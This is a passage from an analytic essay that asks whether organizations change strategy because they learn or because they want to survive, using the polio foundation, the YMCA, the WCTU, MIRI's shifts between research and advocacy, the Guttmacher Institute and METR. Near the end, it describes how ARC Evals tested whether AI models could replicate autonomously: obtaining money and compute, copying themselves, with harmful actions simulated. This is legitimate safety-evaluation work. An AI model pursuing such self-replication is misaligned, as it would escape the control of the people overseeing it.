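The foundation depended on small gifts from tens of millions of Americans, so any problem it took up had to threaten people of every region and class. This ruled out some large problems. The health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled in an oral history at Columbia University that when O'Connor announced the vaccine's success in April 1955, the press quoted him as calling mental health the country's greatest single problem and saying the foundation was considering it. The foundation decided against it because its leaders expected the stigma to put the public off and did not know what volunteers would do. They also rejected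 the problems of old age, partly because O'Connor thought the chapters would not be interested. They chose arthritis and birth defects, which could disable children as polio did, and hoped to apply the foundation's research expertise to them.

O'Connor announced the new program in July 1958, after the foundation had largely reached its old goal, so this was goal succession. But the needs of the fundraising operation helped determine the new goal, and their influence is hard to separate from a sensible wish to work where the foundation had skills. O'Connor said that closing an organization with so much talent and experience would be "a criminal disservice" to the public. He may have been right, but one would expect the head of an organization to think so.

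The transition went badly. Contributions peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, then fell for ten years because the public thought polio was over and had little enthusiasm for the new causes. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for treating polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for this care but ended the program in 1960. Many volunteers left. In 1964 the foundation handed arthritis over to a reorganized charity for that disease. In 1965, when birth defects were the foundation's main cause, contributions rose for the first time in a decade.

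In 1957 the sociologist David Sills published *The Volunteers*, a book about the foundation, and correctly predicted that it would adopt a broader goal. According to Sklair, Sills sorted 234 volunteers into four types, and the largest, at 42%, were "joiners," who took part mostly for the sake of taking part. The later losses are more surprising because such people might be expected to move easily to a new cause. Sills worked at Columbia, where the foundation had commissioned the same number of interviews, so the classic study of this case probably drew on the organization's own planning research.

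The Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) changed without a victory or a crisis. In Bridgespan's *Reinvigorating the YMCA's National Network*, Neil Nicoll, a former head of the American organization, says it began in the 1850s as a small movement for young men moving from farms to cities. Between about 1860 and 1900, its local associations debated how much to emphasize physical development and general evangelism, while openly religious programs declined.

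Zald and Denton attributed this flexibility to the organization's dependence on paying clients and its structure as a federation of local associations. They also pointed to its professional secretaries, who had no highly developed ideology and depended on local boards, and to its goal of developing character, which was broad enough to justify a wide range of programs. A gymnasium was a poor substitute for a prayer meeting if the aim was to save souls, but it may have been the better means if the aim was to keep young men out of trouble in a strange city. The vagueness of "character" makes it nearly impossible to decide between these accounts, and it must have been useful to an organization that depended on fees.

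The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) fits the argument worst. It campaigned against alcohol and became the largest women's organization in the United States, according to VCU Libraries' *The Temperance Movement*. Gusfield (1955), in *Social Structure and Moral Reform*, studied its journals and reports and interviewed its leaders. Before Prohibition, the WCTU presented temperance as a remedy for the problems of the underprivileged. After Prohibition was repealed in 1933, it no longer represented the dominant social classes, and its doctrine came to express moral indignation at upper-middle-class life. Between 1885 and 1950, its local leaders came increasingly from lower on the social scale.

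Gusfield concluded that this history conflicted with theories in which movements adapt to their surroundings. An organization trying to survive would presumably have softened its views on drink to win back respectable opinion, but the WCTU kept its doctrine. Another possible explanation is that it adapted to a smaller audience, since indignation at the comfortable classes suited its remaining members. An organization can also avoid goal displacement without learning. Prohibition had been a national trial of the WCTU's remedy, and an organization could stay loyal to its doctrine while ignoring the result.

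### Four criteria for judging a change of strategy

To tell learning from goal displacement, one needs facts that would probably differ between the two. These cases suggest looking at the reasons leaders gave before the change, what the organization gave up to make it, when it happened relative to changes in funding and evidence, and what the organization still measures.

O'Connor's 1951 remark and the 1954 surveys show what the polio foundation's leaders were thinking before they had a decision to defend. But a record's content matters as much as its date. Much of that early planning was about whether the organization could carry on, so it is poor evidence that birth defects were the most urgent problem available. The best record is a statement, written before the leaders had the result, of what result would make them give up. The lack of one counts only a little against them, because people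 can also learn from results they didn't expect.

A change that loses an organization income or standing is hard to explain as self-preservation if its leaders expected the loss. The polio foundation's surveys had led it to expect continued support, and its income had begun to fall before it announced the new program, so its losses are weak evidence about its motives. Knowingly accepting a loss suggests that leaders are sincere, but they may still have judged badly, as the WCTU's long decline in standing illustrates.

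It also matters whether funding or evidence prompted the change, though both can contribute. The polio foundation could stop working on polio because a field trial had shown that the vaccine worked, but it chose its next diseases partly for their appeal to donors and volunteers. Comparing the dates of new funding and new evidence helps separate the two influences, though a frightening discovery may bring in new donors and change opinions in the same month.

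Finally, one can check whether the organization still measures its old goal. If it has changed only its means, the old measure still applies and the leaders have no good reason to stop publishing it. After a succession, the measure should show that the old job is done, as falling polio cases did. An organization that has abandoned a false belief should be able to name the observation that refuted it. The size of old-age pensions was an obvious measure for the Townsend movement, but the movement's social evenings had no effect on pensions.

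Expected losses and continued measurement deserve the most weight because they are the hardest to fake, whereas a director can always write a memo justifying a change. In AI safety, the main case to which these criteria apply is MIRI's turn to advocacy.

### The same change with different facts

A hypothetical institute with 20 employees and a $4 million budget has spent six years trying to prove mathematically that AI systems of a certain design will always obey a shutdown command. In March it ends the project and starts advising legislators on emergency shutdown rules. There are two versions of this story. In both, the institute issues the same press release and keeps its stated aim that people should be able to turn AI systems off.

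| | Probably learning | Probably displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons stated beforehand | Two years earlier, the director wrote to the board that the project should end if the proof did not cover large systems by this January. It does not. | The press release is the first written explanation. The researchers had extended the proof to larger systems the previous fall. |
| Cost | The main donor pays only for mathematics and has warned that it will withdraw $1.5 million. The institute goes ahead and loses seven employees. | The budget rises to $6 million, and everybody keeps their job. |
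| Money or evidence | Nobody has offered to pay for the new work. | A foundation announced a $10 million program on AI legislation in January, and the institute applied in February. |
| Old goal | The annual report still includes a test of how often current AI systems ignore shutdown commands. | The annual report drops the test and counts meetings with legislators. |

The institute that learned may still be making a mistake, since legislators may ignore its advice or the proof may have been a year from success. The criteria cover only why an organization changed, not whether the change was a good decision.

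Real cases are likely to be mixed. Suppose the director wrote the memo and the proof fell short, but the foundation's money arrived at the same time and the budget grew. The institute then lost nothing by changing course, and both the money and the evidence favored the change. If it keeps publishing the shutdown test, learning is still the better explanation, because the director set the condition two years before the foundation offered anything. Learning would be a weaker explanation if the director had written several memos with different deadlines and later produced the one that fit. The end of the grant would be another test. If the institute went on advising legislators with less money, the grant was probably not its reason for starting. If it returned to mathematics just as a donor took an interest in proofs again, money probably had more to do with both decisions than the memo did.

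## From the Singularity Institute to MIRI, and from research back to advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published plans, newsletters and at least one admission of failure, so outsiders can follow its changes in direction more closely than those of most AI safety organizations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. "Singularity" was a popular name for the moment when machines able to improve themselves would transform the world, and the founders wanted to hasten it.

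*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) explains that the institute at first expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality, so that a superhuman AI would behave well without special precautions. Yudkowsky then began studying how to make such a system friendly to people and concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. MIRI dates its turn to safety to about 2003, while some other accounts give 2005.

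The change took several years, which may be why the dates differ. The institute published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, but Yudkowsky did not yet believe that he could fail. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he dates the break to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realized that building it would have been fatal. He also writes that people who wanted to build general AI respected those who were ready to write code, and that saying "I'm not ready" meant losing standing with them.

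This looks like the clearest case of learning in the institute's history, because it gave up the belief it was founded on. The main evidence is Yudkowsky's own account, written six years later, but it is hard to see how the institute gained money or prestige by telling donors that its original project was dangerous and that it did not yet know how to do it safely.

### Building a movement, 2006 to 2012

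From about 2006 the institute worked mainly on finding people. That year it started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. By 2011 the Summit drew about 1,000 people. Less Wrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, had more than 100,000 visitors a month, and its readers met in local groups in over 20 cities. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel about scientific thinking attracted mathematicians and programmers. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, had begun to build a community in New York in 2006 and 2007. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) credits him with creating a "street-level movement" where there had mostly been internet discussions.

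Some of the projects had little to do with AI. In an interview that Karnofsky (2011) wrote up for the charity evaluator GiveWell, the staff described Vassar's idea for a panel of recognized experts who would interpret the research on topics such as diet.

The institute called this work movement-building, but it was closer to recruitment for a research program that barely existed. It was hardly advocacy in Andrews and Edwards's sense, since the institute was looking for researchers and donors and made few demands that others had reason to resist.

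The institute's *Strategic Plan* (Singularity Institute, 2011), dated August, proposed handing rationality training to another organization so that the institute could concentrate on "Friendly AI," its name for AI with reliably humane goals. The plan listed research for publication first among its near-term priorities. Its stated reasons were that research would advance the mission and make the institute more credible, which would help it raise money and attract talented researchers.

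### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, posted a long critique of the institute on Less Wrong. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute. Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it and thought that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating.

Karnofsky doubted the institute's plan to build a superintelligent machine with "Friendly" goals. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for the machine's safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that would work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether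 to take it. People could use an advanced AI of this kind to study safety before they let any machine act by itself.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, answered in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), and Yudkowsky wrote a separate reply about tools. They argued that a tool could also produce disastrous plans, that developers would have strong incentives to turn tools into agents, and that either design would need experts who understood what the mathematics implied for human values. A system administrator made a similar point in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, saying that once one of his programs answered a question reliably, he usually gave it permission to act on the answer.

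Karnofsky's complaints about the organization, collected in a separate post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, matter more for its later history. He saw few impressive endorsements, and suspected that even Thiel and Kurzweil disagreed with the institute's main views. To him, the staff seemed to consider themselves unusually rational without the achievements to support it. They spent most of their time on blog posts, training and popular books, although their stated goal was a theory of Friendly AI, and they had set few targets for judging their success. In 2009, someone had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, whose budget that year was $541,080.

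Muehlhauser accepted many of the organizational criticisms and wrote that he had been working on those problems before the post appeared. He said research was lacking because a serious Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem, and the institute had to build a movement to get either.

Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he had never been able to run the organization, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Muehlhauser had no management experience when he took over. He read standard advice and called the institute's advisers, most of whom told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. One commenter had watched several charities take years to go from a "band of conspirators" to an organization with professional staff, and thought the institute was quite normal.

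Staggenborg would probably have recognized this change from a founder to a manager. But the organization became professionally managed under a former research fellow who learned the job as he went.

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both wrote that the mission mattered more than the organization, a principle Michels thought officials would abandon in practice. Muehlhauser added that if somebody launched a more effective and equally flexible organization, the institute should probably shut down and try to move its donors and best people there. He then argued that reforming the institute was easier than starting again, much as O'Connor had defended keeping the polio foundation open.

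The institute's turn to research began before the critique, though the critique may have sped it up. The institute had proposed the spin-off nine months earlier, and the eventual buyer of the Summit first approached it in late 2011.

### The spin-off, the sale and the new name

The training work went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). By January 2013 CFAR was a separate 501(c)(3) charity that raised its own money and was led by executive director Anna Salamon, a former research fellow at the institute. The two separated mainly so that the institute could concentrate on research. Muehlhauser said another reason raised in internal discussions was that the institute's own staff needed to become more rational. He also thought CFAR had many more opportunities than the institute to develop something it could sell.

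On December 6, 2012, Singularity University (2012), an educational organization in California that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the singularity.org web address. The institute would continue under a new name, "to be determined." Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team and could not pay for daily operations. A month later, Muehlhauser described the sale as the nonprofit equivalent of a successful exit, investors' term for selling a company at a profit.

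The institute changed its name when it did because it had sold the old one, so the change alone does not show that it was embarrassed and trying to sound respectable. But the contract left the choice of a new name open, and the institute could have picked one that suited a campaign.

MIRI used market research to choose its new name. It reported that researchers felt awkward about working for an organization with a narrow or "partisan" name, and warned that its activities might change. It modeled its name on general ones such as the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory. "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" also reflected the move toward technical research, while the mission remained "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society." The leaders chose the name partly to appeal to people they hoped to hire. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell,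 who introduced the term institutional isomorphism, would call this imitation, since a small charity was copying the naming habits of the universities whose researchers it wanted.

The institute's work changed more than its name did. In the December newsletter, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had "largely focused on movement-building" for 12 years and could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He thought the community was large enough to supply qualified researchers if the institute could afford them. MIRI put its research and research advisers on the front page of its new website. Its media director left in January 2013 because of the sale and what MIRI's *March Newsletter* calls major changes in its communications strategy.

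In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) explained why it was moving from outreach to mathematical research. It was unsure whether more outreach would achieve much. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was doing more outreach, a new center at Cambridge was starting to, and both had a prestige that MIRI couldn't match. MIRI chose mathematics over broader studies of AI risk partly because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical theory, and partly because mathematicians would work on a clear problem even if they didn't care about its social importance. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

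### What MIRI tried to solve

MIRI divided the theory of Friendly AI into philosophy problems, such as how to work out what people value, and mathematics problems, which could be stated precisely. It hoped the philosophy would gradually turn into mathematics, as the idea of information had in the 1940s.

One of the mathematical problems concerned an AI that improves itself. Suppose the AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is deciding whether to switch on a better version of itself that follows the same rule. It can't check every action the new version will take, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the new version proves safe is safe. If both versions use the same formal system, the AI has to show that this system's proofs can be trusted.

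Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, makes this difficult. It applies to formal systems that can handle ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves the statement "if P is provable here, then P is true," it also proves P. A system that proved this statement for every P would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. The AI could avoid the problem by giving its successor a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. MIRI called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

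The institute tested its approach with a week-long workshop in November 2012. The four participants, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, worked on a related problem. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a version of "this sentence is false." The group gave sentences probabilities instead of calling them true or false, and showed that this avoided many paradoxes of self-reference. They hoped to get around Löb's theorem in a similar way but had not yet explored this.

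MIRI later called this line of work agent foundations. MIRI expected workshops to cost about $5,000 each, and preferred them to hiring until it knew more about how to produce results. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his own next task was to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

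The program's weakness was its distance from the AI that companies were building. Its problems concerned idealized machines that reason by proof, while most progress came from neural networks, which learn from data and which even their makers do not fully understand. A theory of ideal reasoning might still have helped show what could go wrong with any powerful system. But researchers had few chances to test its predictions against a working machine, as Karnofsky had complained.

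In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to new research that involved much more engineering. Part of the aim was to find foundations for AI that would make a system's reasoning understandable from the start, so that researchers would not have to work out afterward what a neural network had learned. In November 2018 Nate Soares, the executive director, announced that MIRI would no longer publish new results by default. He was concerned that some results could help others build dangerous AI sooner, and he wanted researchers to be free to think without first asking whether an idea was safe to share.

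This policy made it harder for MIRI to build a reputation among experts, who can't assess results they haven't seen. A group interested mainly in its reputation would have been unlikely to choose it. But secrecy also protected the program from criticism. Few outsiders could tell if the work was going badly, so donors had to rely on the judgment of the people they were paying.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed." He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI was still looking for another plan. Over the next two years it supported its older research on a smaller scale, discussed AI risk with other researchers and wrote up its views, which had become very bleak. At the end of 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone."

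### The turn to policy

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless or malicious hands. Communications would support this aim, and research would probably rank below both. If governments were unwilling to stop AI development immediately, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch," meaning the laws and technical means to stop it later.

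MIRI gave two main reasons for returning to advocacy. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and some of its staff were more impressed than they had expected to be by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. It had also become more hopeful about public opinion. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum at the US Senate by asking each participant for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan that it knew of was even less likely to work.

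In 2012 Muehlhauser had dismissed the idea of a ban. He wrote in a comment on his reply to Karnofsky that nuclear weapons require rare materials that inspectors can track, whereas AI research requires "a few computers." He added that nobody can easily tell dangerous code from harmless code, and he expected the commercial and military incentives to be too strong.

MIRI's later proposals address part of this objection by focusing on large training runs and the specialized chips they use, which are easier to find than a few ordinary computers. However, MIRI did not list this among its main reasons for changing course, and the incentives remain.

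Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in the strategy update. Thiergart thought that communications and policy could help in the short term, but that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term. Thiergart believed that government advisers, regulators and company managers lacked technical arguments backed by evidence, and that MIRI could supply these better than it could supply philosophical arguments to the public. Over the next one to three years, Thiergart expected more from persuading companies and building agreement among academics than from regulation.

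Some readers thought MIRI was giving up on research too early. One commenter guessed that only 10 or 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to physicists of the late 1800s, who searched for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, until Einstein made it unnecessary. On this view, slow progress might only mean that a few people had started from the wrong ideas. Another commenter warned that if alignment research appeared to succeed, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed for any other message.

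In the reorganization, Malo Bourgon moved from chief operating officer to chief executive and Soares from chief executive to president, Harlan Stewart reported in MIRI's April 2024 newsletter. Bourgon had been helping with administration and workshops at MIRI since at least 2013. MIRI met part of the dissenter's request when it hired a new head of communications and set up a technical governance team. The team began with Thiergart and one other researcher and studied how regulation could work in practice.

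In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's governance team helped draft a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, and Bourgon testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. MIRI (2025) wrote that only a small amount of technical alignment research remained in-house by then. Its 2026 posts include AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and policy memos, one of which collects Chinese statements in favor of international cooperation on AI (MIRI).

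### Judging the change of 2013

The institute stated its reasons for turning to research well before it acted. Its August 2011 plan predates both Karnofsky's critique and the sale of the Summit, so its leaders did not invent their interest in research afterward. But in the same plan, the institute also gave credibility and fundraising as reasons to publish. It still planned to expand the Summit, which it saw as a growing source of money, and the opportunity to sell the conference came later.

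The institute seems to have lost little by the change, so someone who wanted only to preserve the institute could have made the same decision. It gave up an event that had begun to make a profit, and it lost its media director and its Summit organizer, who was also moving to Michigan. In return, it received what Muehlhauser called a sizable amount of money for research. Its winter fundraiser, which asked donors to support the transition from movement-building, met its goal and raised $230,000, including matching gifts.

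The evidence behind the shift to research is less clear. The institute believed that it had done movement-building well enough and that Oxford and Cambridge could do the rest better. This was a sensible argument about the division of labor, but nobody could check what counted as "well enough", and nothing had shown that movement-building was a mistake. The closest thing to a condition set in advance was Muehlhauser's figure of a few million dollars a year for a serious team. In April 2013, MIRI was still short of money for hiring and went ahead with small workshops instead.

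The mission stayed the same in MIRI's announcements, but MIRI did not publish a measure of progress toward it. Later the method became part of the mission. The EA Forum entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes a version from the research years, "to develop formal tools" for designing and analyzing AI systems, with the intention of making them safer. This is a small example of what Merton described, since an institute that exists to develop formal tools can fulfill that mission without making anybody safer.

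The 2013 change looks more like a planned specialization than either displacement or learning. The institute wanted to do research, found a buyer for its largest other activity, and expected more respect for the work it preferred. Research suited both its motives and its interests, so the decision is little evidence of which was stronger.

### Judging the change of 2023

The record is better for the turn to policy. In December 2020, before ChatGPT made AI risk a popular subject, Soares admitted that the research was failing. MIRI would not have another plan for more than two years, so he had no new strategy to justify. That gap is hard to explain if the leaders simply wanted to move to wherever attention and money were growing. But MIRI does not appear to have said publicly, before the research began, what result would make it stop, and because the research was secret, nobody outside could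 check whether it was failing.

MIRI also accepted a financial risk by changing its strategy so much. In its December 2024 update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it was uncertain about its funding, and the version on the Effective Altruism Forum explains that it did not know how many funders of alignment research would also fund policy work. MIRI had shrunk after 2020, when its team was largest, instead of keeping a failing program at full size. The book cost more to produce and promote than it earned, and the 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a goal of $6 million.

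These sacrifices are less impressive than they first appear. MIRI had about two years of spending in reserve, so it could keep operating if donors were slow to respond. It had also told donors that the new strategy might be easier to fund, since more people had heard of the danger and the argument was simpler. Still, its leaders knew the money might not come, and they did not return to alignment research as their main work when the fundraiser fell short.

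Public opinion contributed to the change, as Zald and Ash would have predicted, and MIRI openly acknowledged this. But MIRI lost hope in research first, and the reaction to ChatGPT and the *Time* article then affected what it chose to do instead. An organization that wants governments to act has good reason to consider public opinion, and the reaction was evidence that a campaign might work, though not that alignment was too hard. There is no sign that a particular grant prompted the change.

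The weakest part of the case is measurement. MIRI now reports book rankings, interviews, millions of views and encouraging remarks by members of Congress. It wrote that media coverage was not the end goal, and it wanted to hire someone to find out which communications worked. A reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for concrete reasons to support MIRI rather than other groups in the field. The test of the new strategy would be an agreement between governments to stop, which may be years away if it ever comes. MIRI has no published scale for measuring progress toward solving alignment, the aim of its old strategy, and relies mainly on the opinions of Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues.

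### Two readings of the whole history

The case for displacement is strongest when all the changes are considered together. Since 2000 the institute has tried to build AI quickly, recruited a community, worked on logic, moved to engineering and campaigned for a halt. Yudkowsky stayed throughout, and whenever a program ended or lost its appeal, the organization found another reason to continue. Its mission was as broad as the YMCA's aim of building "character," because almost any activity can be described as helping smarter-than-human AI benefit society. It did not close after the failure of 2020, though by then it could have sent its donors and staff to several younger alignment groups.

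MIRI has also changed how it describes its own past. In 2012 it told supporters that it had spent 12 years largely on movement-building. In 2025 it told them that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research. The January 2024 strategy update is closer to the 2012 account, since it describes 2006 to 2012 as a time of building communities. The 2025 account may just be a careless summary in a fundraising post, but it is convenient for a campaigner, because a warning that alignment is too hard is more persuasive from people who have spent 22 years trying to solve it than from people who have spent about ten.

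The case that the institute learned depends on what it was willing to give up. It abandoned its founding belief, and later the mathematics that had given it a place in academia. It announced that its most ambitious program had failed before it had a better one. Its demands became more drastic as it aged, whereas under the Weber-Michels model they should have become more moderate. It has worked on the same danger since about 2003, although it could have found easier subjects once AI became fashionable.

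Learning is the better explanation of the changes of 2003 and 2023, because the leaders gave up positions they had defended in public and had reason to expect that doing so would hurt them. Yudkowsky and Soares may still have mistaken the failure of their own approach for evidence that everyone else's would fail, as the commenter who wrote about the ether feared. A good test would be how MIRI responds if other researchers make clear progress on alignment, or if its campaign goes on for years without an agreement. MIRI could make that test much fairer by writing down now what would persuade it to stop campaigning.

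## Spin-offs and new names as ways to separate research from advocacy

MIRI now campaigns under a name it chose partly to attract mathematicians, and its remaining researchers work in the same organization as its campaigners. Other groups have split research and advocacy into separate legal entities or chosen names that emphasize their research. Two ideas that sociologists published in 1983 help explain why.

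### How a campaign group comes to look like a university center

Thomas Gieryn, a sociologist of science, used the term "boundary work" to describe how scientists "attribute certain qualities to scientific claims" to separate them from "some less authoritative, residual non-science" (quoted in Kelly Moore, *Disrupting Science*, 2007).

Officials, journalists and funders tend to give more weight to researchers than to advocates. For example, a campaign group might want a law against releasing AI models that help people build weapons. It can test the models and publish the results together with its demand, or it can set up a testing center with its own staff and board and leave the demand to the campaign. An opponent of the law would find it harder to dismiss the same results if they came from the center.

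Moore objects to an assumption behind much of this research, that scientists draw boundaries only to gain or keep authority. Moore argues that scientists have moral and religious commitments like anybody else, and that some will give up prestige or share their authority with citizens. An evaluator who refuses to take a political position may therefore be protecting a reputation, or may believe that the public should decide.

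Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so similar, even when this doesn't make them more effective. They called the process institutional isomorphism and described coercive, mimetic and normative forms of it.

Organizations become more alike under pressure from the law and from bodies they depend on, a process called coercive isomorphism. US law limits lobbying by charities, for example, so a campaign that wants tax-deductible donations has a reason to write more studies and lobby legislators less. A foundation that asks every applicant for a research plan has a similar effect, even if it never mentions campaigning.

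Mimetic isomorphism is imitation by people who are unsure what works. AI safety groups are probably prone to it, since it is hard to tell whether they are reducing the chance of a disaster that has not happened. Their leaders may therefore copy respected organizations, as MIRI did when it modeled its name on the Santa Fe Institute's.

Normative isomorphism occurs when shared training makes organizations more alike. Researchers learn in graduate school that a serious organization publishes papers, runs seminars and invites visiting fellows, and they bring those expectations to the campaign groups that hire them. They may also need publications to get their next job.

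Together these pressures can leave a campaign group with a research agenda, a fellowship program and a name that starts with "Center," even though nobody decided that it should stop campaigning. Boundary work is usually more deliberate, but outsiders often can't tell whether it or these pressures caused a change. A group may also run a seminar series simply because criticism from colleagues catches mistakes.

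### The Guttmacher Institute and Planned Parenthood

Planned Parenthood Federation of America provides contraception and abortion and campaigns for access to both. In 1968 it began hosting a new research body, the Center for Family Planning Program Development. Congress was then taking its first steps toward national and international family planning programs, and the center hoped to give officials and the public a factual basis for their decisions. The center is now called the Guttmacher Institute. According to its published history, it took more than 40 years to separate from Planned Parenthood.

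The center was legally part of Planned Parenthood, but from the beginning it developed its own program under a National Advisory Council separate from Planned Parenthood's board. It later took the name of Alan Guttmacher, an obstetrician who supported its early work and was Planned Parenthood's president for more than a decade until his death in 1974. In 1977 it incorporated as a nonprofit with its own board but remained a "special affiliate" of Planned Parenthood.

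The institute's affiliation with Planned Parenthood ended in 2007. Planned Parenthood's support was then $395,000, or 3.3% of the institute's budget, and the two organizations phased it out over the next three years. The last contribution, in 2010, was $75,000 out of a budget of nearly $13 million.

The institute gives no reason for either the 1977 or the 2007 decision. The most likely motive in 2007 was credibility, because an organization can usually replace 3.3% of its income, and giving up the money removed an easy objection to the institute's findings. The institute still reports money from Planned Parenthood in unusual detail, noting that a single $50,000 gift in 2013 went to a scholarship fund and did not support its program. It probably includes this note because people kept asking who paid for its research.

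The institute is independent in who controls and pays for its research, but it is openly not neutral. Its slogan is "Center facts. Shape policy. Advance sexual and reproductive rights." By 2026 it had more than 115 employees and a budget of about $30 million, so the break did it no lasting harm, although the growth may have had other causes.

Planned Parenthood did not turn into a research organization. It remained an advocate, and the research body that had grown up inside it left.

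### Why scientists built separate groups for politics

Some scientists had the opposite problem of needing a place for political work outside the respected research institutions that employed them. *Doing good while doing science* (Moore, 1993) uses archives and interviews to examine the Union of Concerned Scientists, Science for the People and the Scientists' Institute for Public Information. The founders of these groups had found that their political commitments clashed with their profession's demand for objectivity.

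Moore traces the clash to changes in the 1950s and 1960s. The political climate became freer, protesters blamed science for helping to make war possible, and the left expected its members to bring their politics into their professional lives. A separate organization let a physicist act on political beliefs without first persuading a university department or professional society to share them.

Fear also influenced the form these groups took. Moore cites Jessica Wang's research showing that more than half of the people the federal government investigated between 1947 and 1954 were scientists. In 1958, scientists at Washington University joined members of religious, women's and labor groups to form the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information. Its founders came from the movement against nuclear weapons, but the scientists persuaded the others that the committee should inform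 the public about the health effects of radioactive fallout without advocating any particular policy.

The committee's founders chose neutrality for several reasons. Earlier attempts to take political stands had failed because few scientists could agree on one. Some feared that a political position would look disloyal, and experts were still arguing about how much harm fallout did. The founders also believed that citizens needed the facts to decide for themselves. The committee is perhaps the closest precedent for groups that test AI models and leave others to decide what to do about the results, and its history suggests that both caution and principle can lead a group to stay neutral.

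Science for the People, which began in 1968 and 1969, rejected that policy. Its members disrupted scientific meetings, refused professional awards and wanted scientists to work directly for the poor and other disadvantaged groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology formed in 1969, combined information with advocacy. Scientists could therefore found a separate organization without committing to keep facts and politics apart.

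Moore found that these groups were more likely to survive if they had regular exchanges with other people and organizations, and that this depended on choices made within months of their founding. Moore also argues that political organizing by scientists helped weaken their authority to speak unchallenged, while scientific claims became more important in political debates. New regulations and visible disasters, such as the severe birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide, also contributed to that change.

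### ARC Evals becomes METR

Most AI safety cases resemble the Guttmacher Institute more than Moore's groups, since one organization grew inside another and then separated from it. ARC Evals was a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the technical nonprofit that Paul Christiano led. Beth Barnes ran the project, and Christiano and Karnofsky advised it.

The project mainly tested whether AI models could replicate autonomously, which means surviving on a cloud server, obtaining money and computing power, and using them to make more copies. The researchers gave a model a task, such as installing a language model on a server, and tools for running code and controlling a web browser. They repeatedly asked it for its next action, carried out the safe actions, and simulated the results of any that might cause harm. When a model tried to send an email, for example, a researcher intercepted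 it and replied as the recipient. The team then slightly changed the instructions to see whether the model could get further.

ARC Evals was already "largely siloed" from ARC's other work before it became a separate organization. In its public description, it wrote that it aimed to assess risks accurately "rather than advocate for 'faster' or 'slower' AI progress." But on the same page it argued that if an AI brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, its maker should not be the only one to decide whether to release it. That is a claim about who should have power over a technology, and no test of a model can establish it. The project was neutral on how fast AI should develop, but it still took a political position.

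The project left ARC in 2023, which METR described as the end of an "incubation period." That December, METR announced its new name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, on its home page. The word "incubation" implies that the founders had expected the project to leave once it could operate independently, so the move is a weaker sign of conflict than a sudden departure would be.

Credibility probably mattered too, because an evaluator needs people to trust its results. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy and refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses free access to the companies' models. These rules show what METR thinks its reputation requires. They are poor evidence of why the project left ARC, since it could have adopted most of them without leaving.

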